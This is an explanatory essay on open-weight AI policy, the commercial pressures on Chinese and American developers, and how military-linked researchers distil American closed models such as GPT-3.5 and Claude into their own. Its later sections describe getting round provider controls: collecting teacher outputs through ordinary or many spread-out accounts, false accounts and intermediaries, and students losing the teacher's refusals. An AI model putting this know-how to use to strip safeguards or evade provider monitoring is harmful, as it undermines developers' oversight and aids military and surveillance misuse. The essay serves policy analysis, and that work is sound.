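The American government wants its companies to release more open-weight models. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront* quotes a White House official who called support for such models a "clear and long-standing policy". In November, President Trump and Vice-President Vance intervened to get Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang as chief executive. People familiar with the matter said the two men did so partly because they saw him as a protector of American open-weight models.

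The White House has also left open-weight models out of its main safety review. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing American news reports, describes a framework that the White House showed to AI companies on 4 August. Officials ask developers to submit closed American models with the most advanced hacking skills for testing before release, and may add open-weight models later if their abilities improve sharply. The exemption is odd from a safety point of view. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after release, so testing it beforehand is more valuable than testing a closed model of the same ability.

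An order made public in October banned DeepSeek from the systems of US federal civilian agencies, and the two House committees want a wider ban. They also want a national programme to help American companies produce open-weight models by giving them public computing power and "lawful access" to leading American models for training, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. The programme would also give foreign armies more models to download.

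### Charging for models that were free

In the report on the House Homeland Security Committee's website, the committees argue that the "monetization phase has begun" for Chinese developers, who are starting to earn income from their popularity. The chairmen point to the stricter new licences for large commercial users. They say the developers have been running heavy losses, with support from state funds and subsidised computing, and they quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who described a strategy of cheap exports and "high-stickiness ecosystem binding".

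Developers of open-weight models have room to charge more. In January 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the same score on Artificial Analysis' index. Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens and GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, so Moonshot could have tripled its price and still charged less than OpenAI.

However, open weights make that difficult. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* points out that any company with servers can offer an open-weight model, so competition pushes the price toward the cost of computing. A developer that wants to raise its price has to restrict those companies through its licence or stop publishing the weights. This gives it a commercial reason to keep its next model's weights private, even if it does not object to anyone's use of the last one.

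The chairmen compare Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress spent $5 billion to replace. Evidence from the companies they investigated suggests that models are usually easier to replace. DoorDash said that replacing one model embedded in its systems would take six months, but that it could switch most of the others almost at once. Anysphere, which built its Composer 2 coding model on Kimi K2.5, told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models.

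The difference within DoorDash comes from how much work is tied to a particular model. If a program just sends text to a model and reads the answer, engineers can often switch models and check that the answers are still good. If they have fine-tuned the model and adjusted other software to the way it behaves, they have to repeat much of that work. A police or command system would probably be closer to the six-month case, and the Pentagon took about as long, seven months, to replace Claude.

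A self-hosting agency can keep using its old weights while engineers prepare the new model. New fees do not apply to the old copy unless its original licence allowed for them. A company that needs the newest model may pay the fees, but an army may download it without paying.

### One remaining supplier

When one developer stops releasing open weights, its users can switch to the next-best open-weight model. If Moonshot kept its next Kimi model closed, a foreign army could use DeepSeek's or Zhipu's newest model instead. Moonshot would lose users, but the effect on the army might be small.

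Even losing every Chinese supplier would have a limited effect at first. On 3 December, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 84 days further behind the closed models than Kimi K3.1 Pro was. If Chinese developers had stopped releasing open-weight models that day and American developers had kept up their pace, users would eventually have been about 84 days further behind. They could have kept using Kimi until an American model overtook it.

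Getting every developer to stop is also hard if each decides separately. Suppose eight developers can each produce a good model, and each has a 90% chance of deciding to stop. If they decide independently, there is a 57% chance that at least one carries on (1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.57). In reality their decisions are connected. An order from Beijing could stop several Chinese developers at once, so the number of governments involved matters at least as much as the number of companies.

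An effective halt would need American, Chinese and European developers to agree on which models were too capable to publish. The agreement would also have to bind any newcomer that reached that level, or the newcomer could publish its model and gain the users that the others had given up. Each developer would need to trust that the rest were not secretly giving weights to their own armed forces. Public releases are easy to detect, but people would already have copied the weights by then, so punishing the developer that broke the agreement would not undo the release.

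American companies would also have a legal problem, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they supply. The leading laboratories have asked Congress for a safe harbour, a legal protection that would let them work together on security threats, including theft and distillation of their models. The Manhattan Institute proposes granting it only to laboratories that promise to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk tests. It considers unpredictable American releases a main reason that developers choose Chinese models. Even if the plan helped laboratories prevent distillation, it could make capable open-weight models easier to download.

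A narrower agreement on hacking abilities looks more realistic, because developers in both countries already hold some of them back. Anthropic has limited access to Mythos Preview, and Moonshot and Tencent have weakened their models' offensive abilities. They did this without a treaty, apparently because both governments and companies fear attacks on their own networks. The two countries have no similar shared interest in keeping translation or text-sorting models from foreign police.

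### Why companies and governments publish weights

Publishing a model helps a developer that is short of chips or customers, because other companies can run the model on their own servers and improve it at their own expense. Luong counts more than 100,000 models on Hugging Face derived from Qwen, and argues that wide use leads to improvements, which attract more users. Chinese customers are less willing to pay for software than American ones, so a Chinese developer gives up less income by publishing a model than an American developer does.

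Open-weight releases give the Chinese state influence abroad and reduce its dependence on foreign technology. Its cabinet, the State Council, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". Luong leaves open whether China prefers open releases or adopted them because American export controls left its companies short of computing power. If the shortage was the main reason, developers may close more of their models once they have enough chips and loyal customers. Alibaba's latest flagship would fit that explanation, but it could also reflect caution about the draft export rules.

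Nvidia has a different motive, because an open-weight model can create thousands of smaller customers who need chips to run it, in addition to the closed developers that already buy many chips themselves. In a letter earlier in 2026, Huang urged the government to avoid "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. Microsoft, Palantir and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz signed it, but Anthropic declined. Amodei argued that sufficiently capable open-weight models could help people use public information to make biological weapons.

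Both sides have money at stake, since Anthropic sells access to closed models. Amodei's argument is stronger for biological weapons than for ordinary surveillance, because a single misuse could kill a great many people and a short delay would give others time to prepare. Huang has the better argument about models no more capable than those anyone can already download, because withholding another one achieves very little.

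If one developer stops releasing open-weight models, it immediately loses users and improvements made by outsiders, while any reduction in misuse benefits everyone, including its competitors. This makes stopping unattractive even to a company that would prefer that everyone stopped.

### A state with nothing new to download

Even if every developer stops releasing open-weight models, a state that has been self-hosting can keep its old model, train a better one, or distil one from the closed models that other people still use.

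The easiest option is to keep using the old model. DeepSeek's R1 came out in January 2025, so a state still using it in December 2026 would have a model almost two years old. It could still draft police reports and translate documents. Staff could give it recent information through document search, and engineers could fine-tune it again or write better software around it. But no one outside the state would be fixing the model's faults, and people would keep finding ways to trick it. In contests such as hacking, the state would fall behind any rival with access to new models.

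Training a competitive model is realistic for very few states. At the price and speed used earlier for Unit 8200's project, the 1.5 × 10²⁵ calculations behind Qwen3-Max would take about 10.4 million hours on one H100 and cost about $31 million. Luong's figure for xAI's Grok 4 is 5 × 10²⁶ calculations, which would cost about $1 billion. Neither amount includes failed experiments or salaries. A state would also need enough chips in one place and people who had managed a training run of that size.

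The state would do better to start from the last weights it could download. Anysphere did this with Kimi K2.5 and avoided paying for pre-training. A military could train the model further on its own documents and recordings, and a wealthy one could do so on a much larger scale. The result might be excellent at the state's own tasks. Matching new closed models across many subjects would be much harder, because the state would have to supply the data, computing and ideas that it used to get with each new release.

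The state would train its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. This method, called distillation, costs far less than pre-training, and researchers linked to China's armed forces have already tried it.

### More than 80 Chinese papers and patents

In July 2026, a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents found that military-linked researchers were using distillation widely. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reproduces the story. Cheung, who had written the Jamestown study of Llama, analysed more than 60 of the papers. Reuters checked them and found about two dozen more military-linked cases.

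One 2025 paper came from PLA Unit 96941, a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing. The unit's researchers wanted a model that could work with sensitive military source code, but considered other companies' models unsuitable for classified information. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries so that it could run entirely inside military networks.

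It is unclear from Reuters' account which code the unit gave to GPT-3.5. If the researchers sent classified code to OpenAI's servers, they did what they had said was unsafe. It would have been more sensible to send GPT-3.5 ordinary code, train the Chinese model on the summaries, and use only that model on the secret material. Either way, the unit no longer needed OpenAI once it had the summaries, and closing its account then would not have affected the model on the PLA's network.

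In a separate case, researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate artificial training examples for a text classifier. They wanted the classifier to help moderate content and monitor social media. Anthropic said that it does not sell access to Claude in China and that it watches for breaches of its policies. GPT-4o has similarly been used to create training examples for detecting harmful Chinese posts.

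Neither teacher was among the best models by the time of Reuters' review. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and Haiku was the smallest model in the Claude 3 family, which Anthropic released in March 2024. The researchers could probably have used a newer open-weight model as the teacher in either case. So although the two cases are good evidence that military researchers use American closed models, they are weak evidence that the researchers need those models.

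Other papers in the review describe using distillation to make models small enough for weapons and vehicles. In 2024, researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology shrank an image-processing model so that drones could analyse live video, navigate and help choose targets after losing contact with their operators. In a study published in 2026, researchers at the Academy of Military Science ran a distilled target-recognition model on tactical hardware and tested it in simulated operations with drones, ships and unmanned submarines.

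Reuters does not say that either of these two projects used an American model as the teacher. Companies everywhere distil their own large models into smaller ones, so the 80 documents do not necessarily describe 80 cases of Chinese researchers taking answers from OpenAI or Anthropic.

Cheung told Reuters that the researchers were trying to transfer the reasoning of Western models, which is harder to teach than correct answers. He said they wanted it for surveillance, cyber warfare and tactical decisions. Such reasoning would be more valuable than the code summaries and sample posts in the two cases that name an American model. The other papers may support his claim better, but the examples in Reuters' story do not show how well the researchers transferred any reasoning.

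There is stronger evidence that some Chinese military researchers still prefer closed models for difficult work. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* summarises a threat report Anthropic published in September 2026. A user Anthropic linked to Chinese research institutions, including the Academy of Military Science, used Claude to write roughly 16 pieces of software for electronic warfare and attacks on air defences. At one point the software's default scenario contained 12 targets in Taiwan. Another user worked on a control system for anti-torpedo weapons and prepared a technical proposal of more than 200 pages.

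Both users could have downloaded Chinese models. They may have found Claude better at writing software, or more convenient. Anthropic's report is the company's own account, but it shows why a state might go back to closed models after years of using open weights.

### What a student model learns

With full access to the teacher, an engineer can train the student to match the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next token. At each point in the text, training tries to reduce this number:

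loss = −Σ q(t) × log p(t)

Here q(t) is the teacher's probability for token t, p(t) is the student's, and the sum covers every token the models can write. Anyone with the teacher's weights can calculate every q(t). A customer of a closed model usually sees only the finished answer, so training on that answer treats q as 1 for the token the teacher wrote and 0 for every other token.

For example, a teacher identifying a ship from a description might give "destroyer" a probability of 60% and "frigate" 40%. A student trained on the full probabilities learns that the two are easy to confuse, while one trained on a single written answer may learn only "destroyer". Recovering some of the teacher's uncertainty from written answers would require asking the same question many times. An open-weight model is therefore a more convenient teacher than a closed model of equal ability.

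A student model trained only on a teacher model's written answers can learn to summarise code, sort posts into a ministry's categories or solve problems in steps, as DeepSeek's six distilled models did. It can also pick up the teacher's errors and political bias, since the answers contain those too.

The student learns only part of what the teacher knows. Examples that cover only software will teach it little about radar, and a small student may be unable to reproduce everything a large teacher can do. Anthropic warned that distilled models may lose the original's safeguards, and a student is unlikely to learn the teacher's refusals if the examples contain only helpful answers. The student's owner also does not get the data, software and experience that went into making the teacher, which would help in building its successor.

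A distilled model therefore becomes outdated just as a downloaded one does. To benefit from a better teacher, its owner has to collect new answers from that teacher and train again. If the teacher is a closed model, its developer regains some leverage during the collection, because it can limit requests, hide the model's reasoning or close the owner's account.

These controls work better against large projects than small ones. Bengio and colleagues report successful distillation with only 1,000 examples, which one person could collect through an ordinary account without attracting attention. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic's report describes an effort that supplied Alibaba with 151 million training queries. Even spread over 1,000 accounts, that would be 151,000 queries per account. Anthropic has a reasonable chance of noticing that volume, though perhaps only after much of the data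 has been taken.

The House committees claim that Chinese open-weight models depend heavily on this kind of extraction. They cite federal investigations which found that major Chinese developers used false accounts and networks of intermediaries to collect answers from American models. If the committees are right, OpenAI and Anthropic could slow the development of the next DeepSeek or Qwen by protecting their own models better. That could affect even a PLA unit that had never opened an account with either company.

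It is uncertain how much they could slow it. Moonshot denied the Trump administration's allegation that it had built Kimi K3 through distillation, and said the model came from its own innovations. Luong credits Chinese laboratories with advances in model design and training that the whole industry now uses. Better protection would probably delay their next models rather than prevent them. A state outside China would still depend on Chinese developers continuing to publish the results.
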